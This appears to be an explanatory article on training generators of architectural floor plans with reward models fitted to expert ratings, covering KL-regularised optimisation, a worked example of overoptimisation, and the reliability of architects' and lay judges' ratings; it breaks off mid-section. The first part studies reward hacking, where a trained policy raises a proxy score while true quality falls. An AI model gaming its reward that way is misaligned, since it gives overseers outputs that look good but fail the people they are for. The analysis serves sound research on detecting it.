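# Training AI on expert ratings of several qualities: when the reward model stops tracking expert judgement

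## Reward models and overoptimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a generative model on tasks where people can judge an output but no program can check it. Examples include designing an apartment whose rooms work together and summarising a long text without losing its meaning. The method turns a limited number of human judgements into a score, then trains the generative model to produce outputs that score higher.

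The policy is the model being trained, and it produces outputs such as floor plans. The reward model is a separate model that engineers fit to human judgements, and it returns a number for any output. This number is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality the judges had in mind. If architects rate several dimensions separately, such as functionality and circulation, a rule must also combine the dimension scores into the one number that training needs.

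### The training loop

Training needs far more scores than people can supply. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a policy at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. Their dataset has 64,832 human comparisons of summaries, and the training set alone took thousands of hours of paid labellers' time. Training then ran for one million episodes, each producing a new summary that needed a score, or about fifteen scores for every human comparison. The labellers were hired lay raters reading summaries of under 48 tokens (word fragments), and experts judging more complex work, such as architects reading floor plans, could hardly supply scores at the rate training needs.

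Engineers sample several outputs for the same prompt, ask people which is better, and fit the reward model to those judgements. They then train the policy to raise the reward model's score, and can repeat the process with new judgements on the new policy's outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this process for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. Their labellers ranked four to nine replies at a time, which is efficient because a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the comparisons were between replies from policies that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A reward model fitted this way is trained mostly on the starting policy's outputs.

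To get from "this one is better" to a number, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, give as the standard form. It assigns each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of a judge preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

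Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of one point gives 73 per cent and a lead of two points 88 per cent. Fitting the reward model means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the comparisons, so that the model gives high probability to the choices people made. Stiennon and colleagues started from their summarising model and added a layer that outputs a single number.

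Because the formula uses only the differences between scores, adding 100 points to every score would change nothing. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A score of 7 from such a model is not equivalent to a 7 on an expert's rating form.

### How far training moves the policy

Engineers rarely let the policy chase the score without a brake. The brake is a penalty on the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far the trained policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

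$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

In words: draw outputs from the trained policy, ask how many times likelier each one has become, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when nothing has changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and an output that has become ten times likelier contributes 2.3 nats each time it appears. Training then looks for the policy with the largest value of

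$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which they had fitted the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues added it expressly against overoptimisation.

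This problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, set out:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ideal optimisation multiplies each output's old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The odds between two outputs change by a factor of $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$, so halving $\beta$ squares that factor. A small $\beta$ therefore means strong optimisation pressure. A real run, which adjusts the policy's parameters with an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation), only approximates this ideal, but the formula exponentiates any error in $r$. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) treats the whole method as this kind of exponential tilt and shows that it can amplify a reward's departures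 from true quality.

There is also a way to apply pressure without training the policy at all. Best-of-n draws $n$ outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Researchers commonly put its KL divergence at

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which grows slowly: 0.64 nats for $n = 4$, 3.17 for $n = 64$ and 5.91 for $n = 1{,}000$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this expression is an upper bound and not, as earlier papers had claimed, an equality. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs. However large $n$ becomes, the true divergence never passes $\log 2$, about 0.69, while the formula climbs without limit. The formula is accurate when every single output is so rare that the $n$ draws almost never repeat one, which is a fair assumption for long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language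 Models*, extended the bound to outputs that vary continuously, as those of image generators do.

KL divergence measures only how far a policy has moved from its initial version. A policy can change a lot in ways that don't affect quality, while a small change of the wrong kind can greatly reduce it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimisation between methods such as reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

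### Overoptimisation and its two sources

Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the quality it stands for falls. If $\hat{J}$ is the policy's mean proxy reward and $J$ its mean true quality, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a single-author preprint, writes the sign of it as

$$\hat{J}(\pi_{t+1}) > \hat{J}(\pi_t) \quad\text{while}\quad J(\pi_{t+1}) < J(\pi_t)$$

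from one training step to the next. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure loses its worth once people steer by it. Reward hacking is the wider term, and it also takes in exploits that raise the score and leave quality where it was. Nobody observes $J$ directly. In practice a reference score, meaning a more trusted score that plays no part in training, has to stand in for it, and how far to believe a reported decline depends on who or what gave that score. Measured curves of this kind exist for single preference scores.

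Lambert distinguishes overoptimisation from overfitting in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online book on the method. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on new prompts. Testing on new prompts with the same reward model will therefore not reveal the problem.

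A reward model's score can differ from expert judgement of quality for two reasons. The first is that the model misjudges the stated criteria. For example, architects ask for good circulation, and the model gives a high circulation score to a plan whose corridor leads nowhere. The second is that the criteria omit part of what experts value. A plan might have good circulation and sensible functions, and every architect would confirm both ratings, but its bedrooms have no daylight because daylight wasn't one of the criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for rewards built from checklists of weighted criteria, calling scoring errors "verifier failure" and omissions "rubric-design limitations".

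Scoring errors and missing criteria need different remedies and different tests. More ratings or a larger reward model can reduce scoring errors, but neither will add a missing criterion. Architects who re-rate the trained policy's plans on the original dimensions can expose a reward model that misjudges circulation, but they would miss the dark bedrooms unless someone also asked them to rate holistic quality, meaning the plan as a whole. Gao and colleagues draw a slightly broader distinction, between a reward model that departs from the human labels and labels that depart from what people intend. The second category includes labels from judges who are fooled, and their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their experiments could not capture the gap between labels and intent, because a large reward model, not a person, supplied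 the reference score. The same limit applies to any experiment whose final judge scores the same criteria as the reward under test.

### A worked example with three plans

Suppose a policy can produce only three floor plans. At the start, it produces plans A and B with probability 0.49 each and plan C with probability 0.02. Experts would rate the plans 8, 4 and 2, respectively. The reward model rates them 7, 4 and 9, so its only large error is on C.

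Take $\beta = 1$. The new weight of each plan is its old probability times $e^{r}$:

- A: $0.49 \times e^{7} \approx 537.3$
- B: $0.49 \times e^{4} \approx 26.8$
- C: $0.02 \times e^{9} \approx 162.1$

The weights sum to about 726.2, and dividing by that sum gives new probabilities of 0.740, 0.037 and 0.223. Mean expert quality is then $0.740 \times 8 + 0.037 \times 4 + 0.223 \times 2 \approx 6.51$. The same steps for other values of $\beta$ give this table:

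| Setting | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean expert quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 5.57 | 5.92 |
| β = 2 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 6.66 | 6.83 |
| β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 7.34 | 6.51 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.29 | 8.38 | 3.86 |

Light optimisation pressure moves probability mostly from B to A, which raises both proxy reward and expert quality. Once B has almost gone, the main way left to raise the score is to move probability from A to C, and every such move raises proxy reward by 2 points and lowers expert quality by 6. At $\beta = 0.5$ the policy's proxy reward is higher than ever, but its expert quality is much lower than the untrained policy's.

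Best-of-n sampling gives the same curve. As the number of draws increases from 4 to 16 to 64, mean proxy reward rises from 6.98 to 7.55 to 8.45, while mean expert quality falls from 7.30 to 6.34 to 3.65. At 64 draws, the true KL divergence is 2.45 nats, below the formula's 3.17, because the formula is accurate only when each output is rare, and the three plans are not.

The reward model would have looked sound in a check before training, because C was rare. When two different plans are drawn from the starting policy, the reward model agrees with the experts about which is better 92 per cent of the time, because 92 per cent of such pairs consist of A and B. (Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time.) A batch of fifty plans has a 36 per cent chance of containing no copy of C. Training at $\beta = 0.5$ makes C common, and agreement on the same test falls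 to about 0.1 per cent, even though the reward model's scores and the experts' judgements of each plan have not changed. Wahi makes the general point that a model judge's mistakes of one class can be too rare to affect a calibration figure and still dominate the optimised policy.

The arithmetic does not show which source is responsible. Plan C might have a corridor that the reward model scores incorrectly, or it might have the dark bedrooms.

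### When an imperfect proxy does no harm

An error in the reward model does not always cause a decline. If the model overrates every plan by three points, each weight in the calculation is multiplied by $e^{3/\beta}$. This factor cancels when the weights are rescaled, so the trained policy is the same as it would be with correct scores. Best-of-n also picks the same plans, because a constant error does not change their ranking.

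Random error does more harm, but the effect is still mild under some assumptions. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy reward then partly selects for high noise. If quality has variance $V_q$ and noise has variance $V_z$, each extra point of proxy reward adds on average $V_q/(V_q+V_z)$ of a point of quality, or half a point when the variances are equal. Quality therefore rises more slowly than proxy reward, but it never falls. Because quality did fall in their experiments, they infer that the error there took some other form, and they mainly suspect outputs unlike those in the reward model's training data.

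Under the exponential formula, as $1/\beta$ grows, mean quality changes at a rate exactly equal to the covariance between quality and proxy reward among the outputs the policy currently produces. In the three-plan example, that covariance is +2.67 before training and −1.74 at $\beta = 1$, so mean quality peaks somewhere between those two points. Agreement between quality and proxy reward on the starting outputs therefore shows only that mean quality will rise at first.

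Lambert calls overoptimisation unavoidable in this kind of training. That is too strong as a logical claim, since an error that is the same for every output is a counterexample, but it may be a reasonable expectation for learned reward models, whose errors are rarely constant. How true reward changes with optimisation pressure also depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. Wahi calculates this for five invented outputs with true rewards between 0 and 0.9. When the proxy overrates two poor outputs that start with a combined probability of 4 per cent, mean true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 before dropping to 0.40 under the strongest pressure. When the proxy instead overrates a worthless output that starts with a probability of one half, true reward falls from the outset.

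## Measuring architectural quality with expert judges

An architect judging a floor plan considers whether the rooms suit the people who will live there, whether anyone must cross a bedroom to reach the bathroom, and whether daylight gets to the back of the building. A reward model for floor plans would have to track these judgements, which no instrument can measure from a drawing. Software can measure areas, count rooms and find overlapping walls, but a plan can pass all those checks and still be poor. In *FLOORA*, Rezaei-Shoshtari, Wozniczka and colleagues (2026) compared generators of apartment-building layouts at Autodesk Research. They examined the drawings themselves and judged that some outputs had badly connected corridors or irregularly shaped flats despite passing every geometric and functional check. The functional check counts corridors but doesn't test where they lead.

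Architectural quality is hard to measure partly because its dimensions interact. Widening a corridor helps circulation but takes floor area from the living room next to it, and moving a staircase to let in light may lengthen every walk to the front door. A brief also has many good answers. One architect may propose a courtyard house and another a compact tower for the same site, so distance from a model solution doesn't measure quality. Some qualities appear only in use, such as whether neighbours hear each other through the bedroom wall. Researchers therefore ask people to judge quality, and the methods differ in whom they ask, what they ask and how far the answers agree.

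### Scores for separate dimensions

The Design Quality Indicator is a British questionnaire for the people involved in a building project, including lay users. *Indications of Design Quality*, by Whyte, Gann and Salter, describes how they developed it with the construction industry before its launch in October 2003. The questionnaire divides quality into functionality, build quality and impact. A conference presentation for the Davos Declaration (2019), an initiative on the quality of the built environment, defines functionality as the arrangement, quantity and inter-relationship of spaces, build quality as how well the structure, finishes and engineering systems perform, and impact as the building's ability to delight and to create a sense of place. Stakeholders first decide in a briefing workshop which indicators are relevant to the project. Respondents later score the building, and an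 algorithm weights the scores by how much each part matters to what they want from it.

The developers originally wanted a benchmark, but at its first meeting their steering group agreed that analysing a building's design quality could not produce a single, universal result. The tool came to score each building against the respondent's own intent for it, so a nurse and a finance director may give the same hospital different scores without either being wrong. A coefficient of agreement between them would have little meaning, and Whyte and colleagues instead tested the tool through trials and users' comments. By February 2003, 72 organisations had signed up and declared 150 uses. Participants particularly valued the discussions that the questionnaire started, which fits the title of Gann, Salter and Whyte's earlier account, *Design quality indicator as a tool for thinking*. For someone building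 a reward model, the tool is more useful as a list of qualities to rate than as a source of training labels.

A dimension can have a much narrower definition. *RenoLayout* (2026), on home renovation plans, tells the judge to assume that every room can be reached without passing through a bedroom, and then to assess how smooth daily circulation is. This wording separates room access, which a program can check, from the smoothness of circulation, which it can't. The judge is a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, so its scores are not expert ratings.

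Asking judges about each quality separately does not guarantee independent ratings. In the halo effect, a judge's general impression of a work influences the rating of each part. An architect who likes a plan's elegance, for example, rates its storage generously too. Suppose circulation and daylight vary independently across a set of plans, each with variance 1, and the judge's general impression adds the same amount to both ratings, also with variance 1. The two ratings will then correlate at 0.5 even though the qualities are uncorrelated. A reward model fitted to ratings of five such qualities would seem to have five sources of information but would depend heavily on one impression.

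Correlated ratings alone do not prove a halo, because good plans are often good in several ways at once. Researchers therefore have to address the problem when they collect the ratings. They can ask judges to score every plan on one dimension before starting the next, give each dimension to different judges, or use separate material for each dimension. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) took the last approach. Two groups of five professional designers ranked graphic designs from four image generators on nine criteria, and each criterion had its own 80 prompts, so no designer judged the same image on two criteria. As a result, the data cannot show how a designer's views of typography and colour combine in a verdict on a single design.

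### One overall rating

In the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, judges give their overall judgement directly. The *Encyclopedia of Creativity* defines the technique as relying on the independent, subjective judgements of people familiar with the field in which the works were made. The judges see all the works before rating any, rate them alone, and receive no definition of creativity. Researchers often ask them to rate technical and aesthetic quality as well, to check that the creativity scores are not just measuring one of these qualities. Jeffries (2012) explains in *Amabile's Consensual Assessment Technique* that agreement takes the place of explicit criteria. If the judges agree that a work is creative, they do not need to be able to explain why.

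The technique's reported reliability is high in writing, where thirteen experts agreed very closely on the creativity of about three hundred stories, personal narratives and poems by eighth-grade pupils. Jeffries asks in the paper's title why research on design creativity has not used the technique more, so its reliability in writing only indirectly supports using it on floor plans.

An overall rating can reflect something that a list of dimensions omits, such as the dark bedrooms. But an engineer can't tell from a 4 out of 10 whether to fix the corridor or the windows, and two judges may give that score for different reasons. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues had architects give an overall rating and answer yes/no questions, which seems a sensible compromise.

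Among Zhu and colleagues' designers, the overall verdict was not consistently noisier than the separate criteria, even though it leaves more to the judge. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones. In the group judging aesthetics, overall preference had a mean tau of 0.159, higher than any of the four separate criteria, which ranged from 0.103 for colour harmony to 0.147 for mood and tone. In the group judging fidelity to a description, designers agreed most on correct text (0.224) and spatial accuracy (0.182), which are close to matters of fact, and less on overall preference (0.163).

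### Comparing plans in pairs

In comparative judgement, a judge decides only which of two works is better. Researchers show each judge many pairs and can then use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the choices into a score for each work. Fifty plans make 1,225 possible pairs, so in practice each judge sees a sample.

Asking judges to compare two designs avoids a weakness of rating scales, which is that people use the numbers differently. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared 600 pairs of mobile app screens and said whether the winner was better or much better. One designer chose "much better" in 0.17 per cent of answers and another in 93.67 per cent. Two designers agreed on which screen was better 62.4 per cent of the time, which is 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the strength of preference counted too, agreement fell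 to 0.11 on the same scale. Zhu and colleagues' designers had an average tau of 0.15 over all nine criteria and agreed on about 58 per cent of pairs.

Architecture has less of this evidence. *FLOORA*'s architects ranked layouts four at a time. In *Rethinking Floorplan Generation with Space Syntax* (2026), a real-estate designer and an architecture student each judged the same 50 pairs of plans without knowing which model had made which. Each pair had one plan from a base generator and one from a version improved with space syntax, a way of analysing how the spaces in a building connect. The designer preferred the improved version in 34 pairs and the base version in 7, and the student in 28 and 14. Both favoured the improved version overall, but they may have both chosen its plan in as few as 12 pairs, since 34 and 28 add up to only 12 more than 50. A reward model has to score individual plans,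 and agreement about which generator is better is much weaker than agreement about which plans are better.

A forced choice also hides absolute quality, because one plan wins even if both are unusable. The questionnaire for the 50 pairs partly addressed this by letting assessors answer that the plans were equal, that they involved a trade-off, or that there was not enough information.

### Juries and occupied buildings

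Design competitions and architecture schools rely on juries, whose members study the entries, debate them, eliminate the weaker ones over several rounds and choose a winner. Discussion can reveal a fault that only one member noticed, such as an escape route that does not work. It also removes the independence that consensual assessment depends on, since a confident chair can persuade four colleagues. Because a jury produces one joint verdict, nobody can calculate its reliability from that verdict alone. The organisers would need a second jury to judge the same entries without hearing from the first, and few competitions have reason to pay for that.

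Evaluation after occupation combines the opinions of people who use a building with measurements of things like temperature, noise and energy consumption. It is the only method that can assess qualities that appear once a building is in use, and the Design Quality Indicator has a version of its questions for this stage. Reliability is hard to establish here because residents usually know only their own building. When one block scores higher than another, the difference may come from the block or from its residents. Neighbours who agree about their own building might still rank ten buildings differently.

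The larger obstacle for a reward model is that nobody will build most generated plans. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* (2026) uses existing buildings in another way, applying the same geometric checks to their plans and to generated ones. Where no standard sets a threshold, the study chooses one at which real plans fail at a declared rate. This comparison gives the checks a sensible baseline, but the study does not test whether anyone would accept the plans that pass.

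### How many judges a score needs

If judges differ at random, averaging over more of them helps, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the amount. Let $r_1$ be the reliability of a single judge, meaning the share of the variance in one judge's ratings that comes from differences in quality between the works. The mean of $k$ judges then has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

With $r_1 = 0.40$, the reliability is $2.0/2.6 = 0.77$ for five judges and $5.2/5.8 = 0.90$ for thirteen. Going from five judges to thirteen adds 0.13, less than the 0.37 gained by going from one to five, because each new judge removes a smaller part of the remaining error.

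Reliability also limits how well a reward model can appear to perform. If the panel's mean is true quality plus leftover error, true quality accounts for a share $r_k$ of the variance in that mean and has a correlation of $\sqrt{r_k}$ with it. Even a perfect predictor of true quality would therefore correlate with the panel's mean, on average, at no more than 0.63 for a single judge, $\sqrt{0.77} = 0.88$ for five judges and 0.95 for thirteen. A reward model that correlates at 0.93 with the same five judges has probably learned their particular habits as well, or has seen their ratings of the test plans.

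Applying the formula roughly to the designers' pairwise choices raises a single-judge reliability of 0.25, as in Peng and colleagues' data, to 0.87 for their full panel of 20. At 0.15, the average for Zhu and colleagues, a panel of five reaches only 0.47, and reaching 0.90 would take about fifty designers. These are graphic and interface designers, and architects judging circulation may well agree better.

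Zhu and colleagues express their own ceiling differently, as how often one designer matches the panel's majority, and put it at 0.741. This is too high because their formula counts each designer's own vote as part of the majority, although they describe it as comparing one designer with the other four. Five people tossing coins would score 0.69 by the same formula. The panels split 5–0 on 17.3 per cent of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1 per cent and 3–2 on 46.6 per cent. If the designer's own vote is left out and a tie among the other four counts as half, these votes give an accuracy of about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for coin tossing.

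The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that judges err independently. This assumption fails when judges confer before scoring or learned the same prejudice at the same school. Averaging does not remove the error they share, which is counted as true quality in the formula. High reliability therefore shows that a panel would give similar scores again, but not that the scores measure what the researcher wanted.

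### Noise and taste

Disagreement between judges has two components that the formula does not distinguish. Write judge $j$'s rating of plan $i$ as

$$x_{ij} = q_i + t_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the plan's average standing among all such judges, $t_{ij}$ is this judge's lasting liking or dislike for this kind of plan, and $e_{ij}$ is accident, such as tiredness or a misread door. A single-judge reliability of 0.40 says that $q$ makes up 40 per cent of the variance. The other 60 per cent could be all accident or all taste.

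Averaging removes accidental differences between judges' scores, but it only hides differences in taste. Suppose half of all architects admire open plans and give one a 9, while the other half dislike them and give it a 3. If everyone gives a conventional plan a 6, both plans average 6, and a larger panel makes that average more precise without making it more informative. A panel with eight admirers of open plans and two opponents would give the open plan 7.8, so who is on the panel determines which plan training will favour.

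Having the same judges rate the same plans again some weeks later can show whether their disagreements reflect taste. A judge who closely repeats their earlier ratings while differing from colleagues has a taste. Consistency within one sitting is weaker evidence. Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues dropped only 575 pairs in which an architect's ranking contradicted their own ratings and kept about 90,600, but the architects gave their rankings and ratings in the same session.

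Peng and colleagues have better evidence that some disagreement is lasting. They fine-tuned a screen-scoring model on one designer's 360 training choices, and it predicted that designer's other choices better than the same model trained on all 7,200 choices from the 20 designers. If the disagreements had been accidental, the model trained on the larger pooled set would have predicted better. In written explanations of the most contested pairs, some designers preferred calm screens with few options and others preferred dense ones. They also disagreed over light and dark themes.

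Zhu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from a test for cycles. A cycle occurs when a majority prefers design A to B, another majority prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. If five judges rank four designs at random, a cycle occurs in about 21 per cent of cases. Zhu and colleagues argue that factions with incompatible tastes should produce cycles more often than this, and that a weak common taste with noise should produce them less often. They rule out factions on every criterion because the observed rates ranged from 6 to 15 per cent.

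The cycle test is good evidence against several camps of similar size with conflicting preferences, but it cannot rule out a minority school, whose preferences an average would mostly erase. If four designers rank the works A, B, C, D and a fifth always ranks them D, C, B, A, no cycle will appear because the four win every vote. Their average tau would be +0.2, which is comparable to the values in the data. Each group did contain one designer who disagreed with the others unusually often, across most or all of the criteria. With five judges and one sitting, nobody can tell whether that designer was careless or held a minority view.

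### Architects and the public

Architects and laypeople are the clearest case of groups that differ in their judgements. *Architects Predict Lay Evaluations of Large Contemporary Buildings* (Brown and Gifford, 2001) used colour slides of 42 large buildings from the 1980s and 1990s. Eight architects and 27 people without architectural training rated each building from 1 ("terrible architecture") to 10 ("excellent architecture"). Another 25 architects tried to predict the lay ratings.

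The lay raters gave higher ratings, averaging 5.55 against the architects' 4.11. More importantly, the two groups' ratings of individual buildings correlated at only 0.14. The architects gave Michael Graves's Disney headquarters in California 2.44, and the public gave it 7.26. The architects who were asked to predict lay ratings came close to the public's average, at 5.37, but were poor at predicting which buildings the public would like. Their predictions correlated at only 0.16 with the lay ratings, but at 0.74 with the other architects' own ratings. The most accurate architect's predictions correlated at 0.47 with the lay ratings, nine architects had negative correlations, and years of experience made no significant difference.

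Brown and Gifford report strong agreement within each group. Those figures describe the mean of a whole panel, however, and the Spearman–Brown formula run backwards gives the reliability of one member:

| Group | Judges | Reliability of panel mean | Implied reliability of one judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architects, own opinion | 8 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Lay people | 27 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Architects predicting lay ratings | 25 | 0.79 | 0.13 |

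One architect's ratings are thus considerably more repeatable than one lay person's, although neither is very repeatable. Noise cannot explain the disagreement between the groups. Dividing the correlation of 0.14 by $\sqrt{0.83 \times 0.85}$ to correct for the imperfect reliability of both panels raises it only to 0.17. With 42 buildings the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a true correlation of 0.4, but that would still be far from agreement.

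The same study suggests how the difference arises. Separate judges, 16 architects and 9 lay people, rated the buildings on six properties such as clarity and friendliness. Different people gave the overall ratings, so the correlations between properties and overall quality cannot come from a halo effect within one judge. Lay ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.71 with lay ratings of meaningfulness. The architects' predictions of lay taste had a correlation of 0.69 with architects' ratings of meaningfulness, but none with lay ratings of it. So the groups see different properties in the same building, as well as weighing the same properties differently, and a "meaningfulness" score from architects doesn't measure the same thing as one from residents.

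To find the physical basis of the differences between architects' and laypeople's judgements, Gifford and colleagues (2000), in *Decoding modern architecture*, related 59 objective features of 42 large buildings to both groups' aesthetic evaluations. Gifford, Hine and colleagues (2002), in *Why architects and laypersons judge buildings differently*, also examined how each group interprets what it sees. In *Conflicting interpretations of architecture* (Hubbard, 1996), planners, planning students and members of the public sorted 15 buildings by criteria they chose themselves. Brown and Gifford cite Hubbard's study among those that found the groups judged some qualities similarly, including how familiar a building seems.

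*AI Judging Architecture for Well-Being* (2025) argues for relying on public rather than expert judgement. Boys Smith and Salingaros consider expert assessment subjective, in conflict with what people like and blind to evidence about how buildings affect the body, so they think designs should be judged by their effect on people. They prompted ChatGPT with ten emotional and fifteen geometrical criteria to judge one pair of British proposals each for a department store, a stadium and a railway viaduct. It chose the more traditional design each time, as 70 to 80 per cent of the public had in opinion polls. The standard for judging ChatGPT's choices was therefore the preference of lay respondents who looked at one pair of images per project.

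The experiment adds little to the argument. Three matches out of three would happen by chance one time in eight, and a rule that always picked the more traditional design would have done as well. The criteria come largely from Christopher Alexander, an architectural theorist whose ideas favour that kind of design. Boys Smith also chairs Create Streets, the organisation that commissioned the polls. He and Salingaros call the work a proof of concept and say the sample is too small for statistical validation. Brown and Gifford's results support the two men's case better, because architects who cannot predict what people will like are poor stand-ins for those people.

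The case for using architects as judges is strongest for qualities that a slide does not show. Few lay people can tell from a plan that two front doors will collide or that a kitchen will need its lights on at noon, and it is too late if residents find out after moving in. Experts can also be more consistent. When 10 experts and 106 nonexperts rated the creativity of 205 poems, the nonexperts agreed poorly among themselves and did not match the experts. But a larger group of lay people can make up for this, as Brown and Gifford's 27 lay people together were as reliable as their eight architects. Greater consistency therefore reduces the number of judges needed, but does not give architects more authority over which façade is beautiful.

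Whether architects or the public should judge a building depends on the quality being rated. Judging circulation, daylight and buildability takes knowledge that architects have and most residents lack. But the public has to live with a building's appearance, and there is good evidence against letting architects speak for the public on it. A developer who trains a model on architects' ratings of all these qualities should describe what it learns about appearance as architects' taste. Averaging architects' ratings with the public's would not settle the matter, because the two sets hardly correlate and their mean would represent neither group well.

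### Why image metrics are no substitute

Panels are slow and expensive, so studies of generated plans often report automatic image scores. The most common is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A neural network that classifies images turns each picture into a list of numerical features, and FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of those features for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

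$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

A lower FID means that the generated plans match the reference plans more closely. FID compares sets of images, so it can't score a single plan. It also measures resemblance rather than quality, so a generator that exactly reproduced a reference set of mediocre plans would score zero, the best possible result. Resemblance can also miss serious flaws, since removing a door changes only a few pixels but can make a flat unusable.

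Two other common scores have similar gaps. The inception score rises when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the set is varied. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares a generated image with one real image, so a good plan scores lower if it differs from the one that was built.

Lin and Ye (2024), in *Architectural Generative Model Evaluation Methods*, compare FID, inception score and SSIM with human ratings of generated school campus layouts. They trained five generators on a dataset of 155 campuses and collected 67 responses, mainly from architects, architecture teachers and students, and designers. The image generator SDXL generally had the best FID, the related Stable Diffusion the best inception score, and an older model, pix2pix, the best SSIM on all but one test site. The human raters gave pix2pix and Stable Diffusion the same score for completeness, 8.50 out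 of 10, and rated Stable Diffusion highest for usefulness as a reference, at 8.58 compared with 8.48 for SDXL. The top-ranked generator therefore depends on the score used. Five generators are too few to estimate a correlation between metrics and raters, and neither human scale covered function or circulation.

Floor plan research has a more relevant automatic score called Compatibility, which counts the differences between the room connections the user requested and those in the generated plan. *Where Generated Floor Plans Stop* reports that the score is approaching saturation on RPLAN, a standard dataset, which makes it hard to distinguish the best generators. The score also covers only which rooms connect, so two plans with identical connections score the same even if one has a generous hallway and the other has a hallway too narrow for a pram.

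Training a scorer on human choices does not necessarily solve the problem either. Zhu and colleagues tested three such scorers, which rate generated images for general appeal or fit to a prompt. HPSv2.1, trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images, matched the designers' majority on 54.3 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. LAION-Aesthetic-V2, which scores the image without the brief, matched it on 49.9 per cent overall and 41.1 per cent on whether the requested text appeared correctly. Disagreement among the designers explains part of the shortfall, since one designer would match the rest only about 60 per cent of the time, but the weakest result, on text, was for the criterion where they agreed most.

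## Building a reward model from several expert ratings

Suppose several architects have scored 1,000 plans from 1 to 10 on function, circulation and daylight, and have also given each plan an overall rating. To fit a reward model to these judgements, engineers must choose which ratings the model should predict, whether to build one model or several, and how to combine three predicted scores into one proxy reward.

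### What the model should predict

The most direct target is the panel's mean score on each dimension. If $r_k$ is that mean for dimension $k$ and $s_k(x,y)$ is the model's prediction, fitting minimises the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scores}} = \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(s_k(x,y) - r_k\big)^2$$

Absolute scores preserve the size of differences. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that converting ratings into preferences gives a pair rated 1 and 5 the same label as a pair rated 2 and 3. But absolute scores also reflect how each judge uses the scale. Engineers can rescale each judge's ratings to a common mean and spread, but this is only fair if the judges saw comparable sets of plans.

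Asking which of two plans is better on each dimension avoids the problem of scale. The loss is then one Bradley–Terry term per dimension, where $y_k^{+}$ is the plan that won on dimension $k$ and $y_k^{-}$ the plan that lost:

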